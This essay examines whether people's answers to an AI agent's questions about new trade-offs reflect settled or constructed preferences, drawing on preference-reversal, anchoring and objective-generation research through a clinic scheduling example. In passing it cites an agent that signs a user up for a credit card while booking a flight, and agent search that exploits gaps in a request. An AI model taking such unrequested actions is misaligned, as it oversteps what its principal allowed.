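# Constructed preferences and what an answer is worth when an AI asks about a new trade-off

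## Asking someone about a trade-off they have never considered

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A settled preference exists before anyone asks, and it stays the same when the question is repeated or fairly reworded. Psychologists have studied the difference for more than fifty years, largely through surveys and choices between gambles. The difference now also matters in practice because people hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending messages or changing a booking system. These agents stop to ask users what they want, and users will often answer even when they have no settled preference.

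Suppose the director of a clinic asks an AI agent to cut waiting times. Patients now wait 30 days for an appointment. The agent reviews staffing and bookings and finds two schedules worth considering. Under schedule A, every patient would wait 18 days. Under schedule B, the average wait would be 12 days, but one patient in twenty would wait 60. The director has wanted shorter waits for years but has never weighed a lower average against a long wait for a few people. The agent describes both schedules and asks which to use. The director says, "B, I suppose."

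The director is the agent's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document the AI company uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes principals, whose instructions count, from third parties, whose interests count although they give no instructions. The clinic's patients are third parties in this sense, since they are the ones who wait but the director makes the choice.

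A preference is a ranking of options, here B above A. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express one. The agent's question is one such procedure, and asking the person to score each schedule out of ten or to name the longest tolerable wait would be others. Framing is the choice of words for a given set of facts. The agent could describe schedule B as leaving one patient in twenty waiting 60 days, or as giving the other nineteen an average wait of about nine and a half. Both descriptions are true, but they may get different replies. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train language models, cites the textbook case, in which people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate".

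The director has no trade-off weight, meaning a figure for how much of one good to give up for a stated amount of another. Suppose that under schedule A, twenty patients wait 18 days each, or 360 days in total. Under B they wait 240 days in total, with one patient waiting 60 and the other nineteen sharing 180. Moving from A to B saves the nineteen 162 days in total and adds 42 days to the twentieth's wait. If a day of waiting counts the same for every patient, B is clearly better. A director who thinks a day added to the longest wait is worse than a day added to an ordinary one has to decide how much worse. The break-even weight is 162 divided by 42, or about 3.9. Above that weight A is better, and below it B is. Few directors would have such a number in mind, but this one lacks even a rough inclination that could stand in for it. According to *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions*, people's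 core values are often fairly stable, while the trade-offs among them are often ill-defined. The director cares about short waits and about not leaving anyone behind, but has never had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### What a clarifying question takes for granted

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks its principal before acting, to learn what the principal wants. Suppose the director runs two clinics and forgot to say which one needed the new schedule. The agent asks, "Which clinic did you mean?" The director had one of them in mind while typing the request, so can answer in one word and would give the same answer if asked again next week.

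The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives Belnap and Steel's definition, under which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. Someone who rejects the presupposition can give what Belnap and Steel call a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer. "Which schedule do you prefer?" presupposes, on its natural reading, that the director prefers one of them. The accurate reply may be the corrective one, "I don't have a preference yet," but the question offers two direct answers, and the director picks one of those.

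In *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, Habgood-Coote (2025) says that ordinary asking, as in "What time does the bus come?", also presupposes that the speaker lacks the answer and the hearer has it. Shared asking presupposes that neither party has the complete answer and proposes that they look for it together, as when the mathematician David Hilbert put a list of open problems to his colleagues in 1900. The agent's question about the schedules has the form of ordinary asking, but the situation is closer to shared asking because neither the agent nor the director knows which schedule the director prefers. The comparison with Hilbert is imperfect, since he picked problems that he thought mathematicians could solve, whereas the director may have no preference between A and B to discover.

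Habgood-Coote also distinguishes asking a question from asking for permission. The agent does both when it asks, "Which schedule should I use?", because it is requesting a report of the director's preference as well as a go-ahead. The lack of a preference undermines the reply as a report but not obviously as a go-ahead, since a director with the authority to set the schedule could decide by tossing a coin. Whether the reply stands as an instruction therefore needs a separate argument.

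Research on clarifying questions mostly uses methods that assume the user already has an answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to ask better questions before it generates an image. They start from a complete description of the picture, remove some of the details, and turn the rest into a short request. A second language model plays the user and answers the assistant's questions from the full description. The assistant earns reward for the share of missing details it recovers. In the test with 76 human participants, people also had a reference image to match. The trained assistant did better with fewer questions. This is good evidence about recovering answers that already exist. However, the simulated user is instructed to avoid any reply that the full description does not clearly support,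 which makes it quite unlike the clinic director.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) criticise the assumption, describing most agents as designed for an "expert user" who can state a full set of preferences when pressed. They asked 25 people, about a quarter of whom claimed to know sweaters very well, to imagine shopping for one, and put ten questions to each about features such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, or could ask for examples or an explanation first, and none of them answered all ten outright. If people need help to say what they want in a sweater, it is hardly surprising that the director had difficulty with a two-sided trade-off about other people's health care. But the researchers' model of the user still gives each simulated shopper a target item, which fixes the right answer for every feature before the conversation starts.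 The shopper needs help to become aware of those answers, whereas the director may have no target that fixes an answer in advance.

The assumption that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out, is much older than AI agents. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on measuring values, calls it an "article of faith" among students of judgment. On that view, the question does not affect the values it measures. But the chapter warns that when people do not know what they want, the way they are asked can strongly shape the values they express.

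Answering a question also affects how carefully a person checks what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner, with an AI assistant's help. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions per decision, each with two options whose benefits and downsides the assistant spelled out. These participants felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the assistant's response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement in their instructions. They let such errors through more often in the parts of the decision that the questions had touched on. The planted errors violated fixed requirements but not stated preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering settled anyone's preferences. It does suggest that a director who has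 said "B, I suppose" will then check schedule B less carefully, and so be less likely to notice that the answer was shaky.

### Why capable agents raise new trade-offs

Nobody can rank options in advance without knowing they exist, so the director was not careless in leaving the matter out of the request. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and must construct specific preferences from more basic values. A more capable agent takes its principal into more situations where the principal does not already know what they want.

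*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's reach as the set of acts available to it. An agent with greater reach faces different decision problems, as well as choosing better among familiar options. The paper models this with two probability distributions, one over the problems the principal would face alone and another over the problems the agent would face. Working alone with a spreadsheet, the director might have added an evening session, which would have shortened everyone's wait by roughly the same amount, and the question of a few very long waits would never have come up. An agent that tries thousands of arrangements can discover that postponing some appointments lowers the average wait further.

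Search of this kind also tends to exploit omissions in the request, a point that *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes about software agents. "Cut waiting times" sets no limit on the longest wait, so a search for the lowest average can settle on a plan that lengthens it. The familiar worry is that an agent will carry out such a plan. An agent that notices the trade-off and asks avoids that failure, but its principal may be unable to answer the question.

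Side effects raise the same difficulty. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a new credit card to get a better deal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), an agent discovers that the factory it has built is accumulating a toxic byproduct. It tells its principal about the material, the options and their likely consequences, and leaves the decision to him. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that an agent sometimes cannot finish its task without some side effect, and that it needs feedback from users to strike the right balance because this depends on how much they will tolerate. That is sensible advice when users already have a tolerance to report, but a principal who has just learned of the byproduct may not have one.

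Agents already ask their users to make many choices. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Claude to classify why it stopped. Offering the user a choice between proposed approaches accounted for 35% of the stops, and clarifying a vague or incomplete request for 13%. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Programmers surely have firm views on many of the choices in that 35%, and the figures do not separate those from trade-offs that are new to the user. Still, if harder tasks bring more questions, they probably also bring more questions like the director's.

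### Three faults in a reply

"B, I suppose" can mislead the agent in three quite different ways, and the words alone do not show which of them has occurred.

The director may have misunderstood the facts. Someone who hears "an average of 12 days" can easily picture everybody waiting about 12 days and overlook the one in twenty. People do miss things in what an assistant tells them. In a pilot for their experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people three recommendations each. Six people noticed that one recommendation broke a stated requirement, and only one person noticed that another contradicted its source. The remedy is to explain the schedules again, perhaps by describing one unlucky patient's wait.

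Or the director may have a firm view and misreport it, perhaps having always held that no patient should wait more than six weeks but mixed up the letters. More often, people have trouble putting a view into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but did not think to rule out. In their experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw only the earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of each person's later ones, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the written instructions. The gap is small, but instructions that an AI wrote in the participants' place worked about as well as the choices, so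 people failed to write down useful information that could have been put into words.

Some of those participants may have had less to convey. Those whose choices more often broke the standard consistency rules for decisions under risk were harder to predict from either source, especially from their own instructions. People may later choose differently from what they wrote because they described their preferences poorly, or because they had no stable preference to describe.

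The remaining possibility is that the director understands both schedules and says the intended letter, but had no ranking of the two before the agent asked. The reply is then an improvised answer. It may express a constructed preference: the director thought for a moment, the 12 days stood out, and B seemed right. It may also be a non-attitude, a reply from someone who has no view but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, constructed preferences carry a partial signal of what a person cares about, while non-attitudes carry none. The hesitant "I suppose" is a weak clue at best, since plenty of people with firm opinions talk that way. A confident tone would not settle the matter either, because questioning people who are unsure of their values can produce judgments more extreme than their actual views warrant, according to *Knowing What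 You Want*.

The director already understands the schedules, so explaining them again will not help. A better way of reporting preferences will not help either, because the director had no preference to report. Yet the agent has a reply from someone with authority over the schedule, and if it acts on that reply, one patient in twenty will wait 60 days. What can the agent learn from the reply about what the director wants, and what does the reply entitle it to do?

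## Are preferences retrieved, discovered or constructed?

What the agent can learn from "B, I suppose" depends on where the answer came from. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to separate three views of what a preference is. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

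The umpire who calls pitches as they are represents the retrieval account, in which people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table, and answer a question by looking one up. The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that a preference, like body temperature, exists before anyone measures it, but the person may misread it. Economists have developed this view into the discovery account, which adds that people read their preferences better as they gain experience. The umpire who thinks a pitch is nothing until he calls it represents the construction account, in which people form a ranking while answering. Slovic lists several ways they do this, such as starting from a handy number and adjusting it, going by the most important attribute, or bringing in a new consideration that favours one side.

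The accounts differ over procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking of options. Physical measurement satisfies this principle, since a stone that is heavier than another on a pan balance is also heavier when each is weighed alone on a scale. The clinic's agent could ask the director to choose between schedules A and B, or ask how long the unlucky patient's wait could get, with the average held at 12 days, before B stopped being better than A. A director who picks B but answers "40 days" has given two opposite rankings, because B involves a wait of 60 days.

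If preferences are retrieved, the answers to two equivalent questions will agree, apart from occasional slips. If preferences are discovered, the answers may disagree at first, even in a consistent direction, but they should come to agree with practice, and the final ranking should not depend on which question came first. If preferences are constructed, the answers will disagree in a direction predictable from the questions. Practice may still make them stable, but where they settle can depend on something arbitrary at the start. Initial disagreement is therefore evidence against retrieval only, and one has to look at the answers after practice to choose between discovery and construction.

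### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1968 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the probabilities of winning and losing, whereas the prices they put on gambles depended mainly on the sums of money. The two psychologists reasoned that they could build a pair of bets so that a person would choose one and put a higher price on the other. They confirmed this in several experiments, one of them on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Each player there chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A typical pair looked like this:

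- P bet: pays 12 chips with probability 11/12 and otherwise costs the player 24.
- $ bet: pays 79 chips with probability 2/12 and otherwise costs the player 5.

A chip was worth 25 cents. The two bets have the same average payoff, since (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) and (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) both come to 9 chips. Players chose them about equally often, yet they priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time overall and 87% of the time when they had chosen the P bet. A player's choice therefore barely helped predict which bet that player would price higher.

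Errors equally likely in both tasks could not produce this pattern, because they would leave the $ bet about as popular in choices as in prices. Randomness may still contribute. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to random variation in people's choices combined with a real effect of how they respond.

The inconsistency can be expensive. Suppose a player prefers the P bet but prices it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 12. An experimenter sells the player the $ bet for 12 chips, swaps it for the P bet, which the player likes better, and buys the P bet back for 8. The player has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants kept to their answers even when they could lose chips this way.

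Economists had reason to worry about preference reversals, because their theories assume that people rank options consistently. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including the suspicion that participants behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for income and task order, tested for bargaining habits, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Other economists raised the payoffs, and one laid the money that was at risk on a desk in front of each participant. According to Slovic, this made reversals somewhat less common, but many remained.

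A reversal can arise in two ways. The person's preferences may be intransitive, running in a circle: they prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to a sum of cash, and the same cash to the P bet. Or the prices may not match the choices, which is a failure of procedure invariance. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by adding a sum of cash between the person's two prices and having the person choose between each bet and the cash. For the player who priced the bets at 8 and 12 chips, the sum could be 10 chips.

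| P bet or 10 chips? | $ bet or 10 chips? | Source of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $ bet | Intransitive preferences |
| Chips | Chips | Price of the $ bet too high |
| P bet | $ bet | Price of the P bet too low |
| P bet | Chips | Both prices wrong |

Only about 10% of the reversals in this study were intransitive. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, in which people's choices gave one ranking and their prices gave another. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals occurred because people priced the long-shot bet higher than their own choices implied. The method does not show that choices come closer than prices to what someone really wants. Some later experiments with delayed payments have found much more intransitivity, so the 10% figure does not hold in every setting.

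### How the question changes the answer

One explanation of the high prices is anchoring, in which a starting number pulls a later estimate toward it. Someone pricing an attractive bet may start from the amount to win and adjust downward for the chance of losing. This rough adjustment leaves the price too close to the starting point. For the $ bet, the starting point is 79 chips, which is 70 above the average payoff. For the P bet, it is 12, only 3 above. A seller who adjusts nine-tenths of the way to the average payoff will price the $ bet at 16 chips and the P bet at 9.3. When the same person chooses between the bets, they don't need to produce a number, so the 79 chips have less influence.

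Tversky and colleagues offered a broader explanation, called scale compatibility: an attribute weighs more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price and the winnings are both sums of money, whereas a probability has to be converted first. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. In one test, the prizes included a week's pass to the local cinemas and a dinner for two, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Matching units therefore seem to matter, but more than half of the reversals remained without them.

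Preference reversals also occur without risk. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they demanded more cash today to give up the later payment than to give up the earlier one.

When people choose between two options, they lean towards the one that is better on the more important attribute. That attribute counts for less when they have to adjust a figure until the options are equally good. Researchers call this the prominence effect. Slovic describes a problem about two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Asked to choose, 67% of respondents took that programme. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a choice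 of the programme that saved more lives. Different people did the two tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. Going by the most important attribute is easier than working out a trade-off, and easier to justify to other people.

An experiment on environmental values found preference reversals within individuals. Participants chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a cash value on each. In 41% of cases, they chose the cleaner air but gave the computer the higher value. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people think of reasons, and the reasons for clean air are nobler, while most people roughly know what a computer costs.

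The clinic's agent cannot avoid these effects by picking the right format, because every format biases the answer in some way. Asking "A or B?" encourages the director to go by whichever consideration seems more important. Asking for the longest acceptable wait requires an answer in days and draws attention to how long the unluckiest patient will wait.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

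Preference reversals don't show whether people would settle on one particular ranking with more practice. To study this, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), gave people an irrelevant number before their first valuation and tracked their answers from then on.

In the best-known experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others. For the keyboard, students with the top fifth of numbers offered $56 on average, and those with the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball from the same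 list, so they had a firm ranking of the two products without a firm idea of what either was worth to them.

Perhaps the students took the number as a hint about quality. The next experiment made that explanation unlikely by using something people could sample in full beforehand. Its 132 participants first listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched noise. Some were then asked whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, others were asked the same about 50 cents, and the rest were asked neither. Over nine rounds, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had asked for less heard the noise and received the drawn price, so honest answers were in their interest. People who had first seen 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had first seen 50 cents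 asked for 60. The gap showed no sign of closing over the nine rounds. Within each group, people sensibly demanded more for longer noises.

Ariely and colleagues think that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. An accident fixes the first answer somewhere in that range, and people remember it and keep later answers consistent with it. One participant's nine answers would therefore look to an observer like the product of a settled preference. Another of their experiments supports this account. Participants heard three different noises, with suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third noise everybody had seen all three sums, but those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who began with 90 asked for 63. If people had been treating the sums as information about the noises, the order should not have mattered.

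In a version of the experiment with longer noises and higher payments, participants also ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The starting number changed the price they asked but had no detectable effect on this ranking. It changed the exchange rate between annoyance and money, and the trade-off weight that the clinic director lacks is also an exchange rate.

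Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the product experiment in a laboratory with somewhat different goods. In the original experiment, correlations between the random number and the price ranged from about 0.32 to 0.52. In the new one, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 when participants named selling prices, and only one of these was statistically significant. They were close to zero when participants named buying prices. A further experiment with lotteries found no anchoring.

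In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List reran the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Students who saw the higher starting sum asked for 29% more than those who saw the lower one, a difference that was about half the original effect and not statistically significant. The researchers caution against drawing conclusions from one small experiment, and they could not fully compare the results because the original data are lost. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson object that the result is too noisy to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to push them down, and the data are compatible with both a sizable effect and no effect. Simonsohn also reports that the social security experiment works when he repeats it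 with his students every year.

Larger collections of evidence favour a real but more modest anchoring effect. In *Anchoring in economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. Paying participants for their answers did not clearly change it. *Anchoring in Payment* describes field studies of almost 22,000 people who chose how much to pay for something. Suggested amounts influenced real payments, but several features that were supposed to strengthen the influence made no difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports a large average effect, but it covers judgments of every kind, including estimates of facts.

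An irrelevant number will not usually triple what someone is willing to pay. But most of this work measured the number's initial effect, and there is much less evidence on whether answers with different starting points converge as people repeat the task. The evidence on convergence is the part of the 2003 results that counts against discovery, and it comes mainly from the original experiments. The evidence against retrieval is stronger, because preference reversals do not depend on random numbers and persisted despite determined attempts to remove them.

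### The case for preferences that exist beforehand

Charles Plott, who had tried to make preference reversals disappear in 1979, proposed a way to reconcile them with stable preferences in his 1996 discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people first respond to an unfamiliar task impulsively and with a good deal of randomness. Practice, incentives and feedback then make their choices more consistent, until the choices reflect preferences they already had. At a further stage, people also take into account that others are choosing rationally. If Plott is right, an experiment that tests people in their first half-hour with an unfamiliar gamble mostly measures inexperience.

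Results from some markets fit Plott's hypothesis well. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu in 1990, and later Cox and Grether, eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James describe the result in Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996) as only a reduction. Either way, the effect had survived higher payoffs and money on the desk, but it shrank or disappeared when people could see what their inconsistency cost them and try again. Plott's hypothesis predicts that people would need this practice, which the retrieval account has trouble explaining.

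These results do not show that the traders found a preference they already had. A player who prefers the P bet but prices it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 12 can stop the losses either by lowering the price of the $ bet below 8 or by starting to choose the $ bet. Either change removes the contradiction that caused the losses, so people could learn to be consistent without learning anything about what they want. Plott's case would be stronger if players who began with different answers reliably ended with the same ranking that they give in other settings.

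Traders may also copy one another. Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids to the market price, and they tested this idea by auctioning the unpleasant noise to groups of six to eight people. Within each group, the bids drew closer together over nine rounds. But the groups that had started from 10 cents and those that had started from a dollar stayed apart. For the 60-second noise, the average bid was 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the dollar groups. In these auctions, agreement among bidders was not evidence that they had found how much the noise really bothered them. However, the experiment had only 53 participants, and it did not directly test markets for gambles, where traders who keep playing learn how the bets turn out.

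In 2008, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defended pre-existing preferences on other grounds. He argued that researchers had focused so much on momentary influences on choice that they neglected inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions to like or dislike something. These can lie dormant until the person meets the right object. For example, someone may be disposed to love a product that no one has invented yet, and will find this out on trying it. They could not have described this preference beforehand, but it would be odd to say that the first questionnaire about the product created it.

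James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied that constructed preferences can be stable. People can build a preference from lasting things, such as general values and memories of earlier choices, and will then often build the same one again. On this view, it is more useful to study when preferences are stable than to ask whether they were inherent. Both sides accept that people bring something lasting to a new choice, but they disagree about whether it is enough to determine the answer. It may well be enough for a food or a pillow, because the body responds to the thing itself. When two values conflict, the same values and memories may support either answer.

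In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) examined which kinds of experience make preferences stable. They had 84 students judge unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and how many points, worth money, the listener earned. One group began by reading descriptions of noises, and another heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which one noise was as loud and as long as the other but earned fewer points. The last group made hard choices with real trade-offs. Everyone then chose between the noises in 45 new pairs and finally rated all the noises. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice conflicted with the person's final ratings.

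Over the session these conflicts became less frequent in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that this group's preferences had stabilised early, because it had already faced the trade-offs. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the total number of conflicts did not differ significantly between the groups they compared. Yet people who had practised on easy choices were more confident in their later answers than people who had practised on hard ones, apparently because the task had seemed simple. Those who had only listened to the noises started out confident but became less so as they faced real trade-offs.

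In a second study, 182 people estimated a range for the weight an average student would give each feature of products such as bicycles and microwaves. Those who had first chosen between two products gave somewhat narrower ranges, though the difference was marginal. Because the estimates were for an average student, they are only indirect evidence about the participants' own preferences.

Hoeffler and Ariely think people construct preferences when a kind of choice is new to them and rely on stable ones once they have experience. This seems right as a description of what happens, but it doesn't show whether people discovered or constructed those stable preferences. People whose choices match their later ratings may have found a preference they already had, or may be repeating one they constructed.

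### A choice made once, without feedback

The director has none of the conditions that made reversals disappear. The clinic will adopt one schedule, so there is no series of trials. News about how patients fared will arrive months later, if at all, and no trader is there to profit from the director's contradictions. By Plott's own account, such a person is still at the stage of giving impulsive and partly random answers. On both the discovery and construction accounts, then, a different but equivalent question could easily have produced an answer other than "B, I suppose". The accounts differ only on whether an answer already exists that the director would reach with enough experience.

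It is hard to see what experience that would be. Someone who wonders about a noise or a pillow can try it, but the director will not sit through the 60 days. A year under schedule B would show how many patients got worse or gave up while waiting. These facts about the consequences matter, but two directors could accept all of them and still weigh the longest wait differently. Meeting one of the unlucky patients might change the director's mind, but an observer could equally well say that the director had discovered a concern or formed one. Construction looks like the better account of the trade-off itself, though retrieval remains plausible for the values that go into it, which the director held before the agent asked. The director's preferences may also be incomplete, so that even long thought would not produce a ranking of A and B.

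The experiments may still exaggerate how easily the director's answer can be changed. Lichtenstein and Slovic's two bets had identical average payoffs, so the choice was nearly a tie for many people, and a small change in the question could reverse it. Where one option is much better, changing the question will rarely reverse the ranking. In terms of Ariely and colleagues' idea of a range, a director who would accept any weight between one and two for the longest wait is well below the break-even figure of 3.9, and should favour B under almost any fair question. If the range runs from one to ten, how the question is asked can determine which option the director chooses.

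The director also has more at stake than a student pricing chocolates, and may have to defend the schedule to patients and staff. These pressures may not make the director's answers steadier. Financial stakes did not remove preference reversals, and having to give reasons could even strengthen the prominence effect, since people go by the most important attribute partly because that choice is easy to defend. The highway and clean-air problems resemble the clinic's more closely than the bets do, because they set a public good against something else and few people have faced them before. But they were posed in questionnaires, to people who were not responsible for making such decisions.

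It is even harder to predict which way a particular question would bias this director's answer. In the highway problem, the researchers could presume that most people would consider casualties the more important attribute. In the clinic, the director chose the average wait as the target, but the patient who waits 60 days is easier to picture, and either could have more influence on the answer. An agent that does not know the direction of the bias cannot simply correct for it.

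## Unnoticed considerations and unset priorities

An oversight can spoil the director's answer, as can the wording of the question. Suppose the agent had reported only the average waits, 18 days under schedule A and 12 under schedule B. The director would have picked B without hesitating. On hearing that one patient in twenty would wait 60 days, the director would have cared at once, without being told why long waits are bad. In this version, the long waits are an unnoticed consideration, something a person hasn't thought of but would count for or against an option as soon as it came up.

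In the original conversation, the agent did mention the long waits. The director still had no trade-off weight and so did not know whether a day added to the longest wait counts as much as two ordinary days or five. Explaining who would wait 60 days and why would not settle that.

The two problems are connected. A director who sees only the clinic's averages thinks that B saves each of twenty patients 6 days, or 120 days in total. A director who also sees the long wait would calculate B's advantage as 162 − 42w, where w is the weight on a day added to the longest wait. This equals 120 when w is 1, so a director who hasn't noticed the long waits chooses as if a day counted the same for every patient, but has never decided that it does. Mentioning the long waits exposes this assumption but doesn't determine what w should be.

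Sometimes mentioning a consideration is enough to settle the choice. If the clinic has a rule that nobody may wait more than 45 days, the news about the 60-day wait rules out B. The director doesn't need a weight either if the new consideration favours the option that was already ahead. But if it favours the other option, an easy choice becomes a hard one. Each further consideration can make the choice harder, because it can add another weight to set. If the value of an option is a weighted sum of how well it does on n considerations, ranking the options may take as many as n − 1 relative weights, or thirteen for fourteen considerations.

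### How much people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how many considerations people overlook in decisions that matter to them. Business students first wrote down every objective they thought was relevant to a decision. They then read a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down. The students recognised the remaining ticked objectives as their own only after reading them.

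In two of the experiments, the decision was which business school to attend, and the students had already made it. In the third, the students were looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, and the researchers sent them a reminder halfway through.

| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Written down unaided | Recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
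| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The paper's abstract says that people omitted nearly half of their objectives, but in each experiment the average was slightly more than half. People often missed objectives they considered important. In the first experiment, 71% of students had overlooked at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had overlooked the most important one. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and the figures rose to 79% and 35%. The internship students rated each objective from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to those they had written down and 6.8 to those they had missed.

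In the first experiment, the students who wrote the least did not recognise the most afterwards, as they should have if they had just been lazy when they wrote their lists. The high ratings count against the idea that students ticked extra objectives to look thorough, especially as the internship students gave only 2.9 to a decoy objective about mentoring other employees, which none of them had mentioned.

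The list may have created some of the concerns it seemed to reveal, and this is harder to rule out. A student who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" can easily agree that this matters, even if they never cared about it before. The delay before the ratings does not rule this out, because people can form a preference on the spot and then stick to it, as Ariely and colleagues found with the prices people set for listening to unpleasant noises.

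Executives at a technology company did no better than the students. Keeney interviewed twelve leaders of Seagate Software for about an hour each and prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders. Their combined answers contained 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named 14, and only one named more than half. The group later agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted to achieve. This is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because an executive may accept a colleague's objective for the company without having overlooked a concern of their own.

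Bond and colleagues measured importance, which is different from a trade-off weight. A student who gives 7 to good pay and 7 to a convenient location has not said how much pay they would give up to live near their family. That depends on how much the pay and locations differ between the internships on offer. Likewise, the director could rate short waits and fairness to every patient both 9 out of 9 and still be unable to choose between A and B.

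### Getting people to notice more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that a request like "Have you missed anything?", which an agent could easily make, does very little. They asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship, then gave them a second chance to add to the list under one of six instructions. The first lists averaged 6.4 objectives. Students who were only asked to review their list added 0.55 on average, and four out of five added nothing.

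Other students first read a warning that people typically list less than half of their important objectives on the first attempt, and they added 2.8 objectives. A target helped further: students added 3.1 when asked for at least three more, 3.9 when asked for six, and 4.9 when asked for nine. Students who got the warning along with categories such as tangible benefits and professional skills added 3.6, not reliably more than those who got the warning alone. Across the experiment, students rated their additions about as important as their original objectives.

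Giving examples backfired in another experiment, which had 158 participants. Those who saw four sample objectives before listing their own reasons for choosing a business school later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those who had no help. Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples anchored people's thinking. Three of the four were about reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might do less harm. Narrow thinking seems to be a large part of the problem. When the researchers asked students to reflect on objectives they had missed in choosing a poster, about half blamed thinking too narrowly and about a third blamed not thinking enough.

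If the clinic's agent begins with the long waits as an example of a drawback, the director may think harder about waiting and overlook the receptionists who will have to phone patients and move their appointments. The agent would probably do better to get the director's own list first, warn that such lists usually leave out about half, and then add what it has found.

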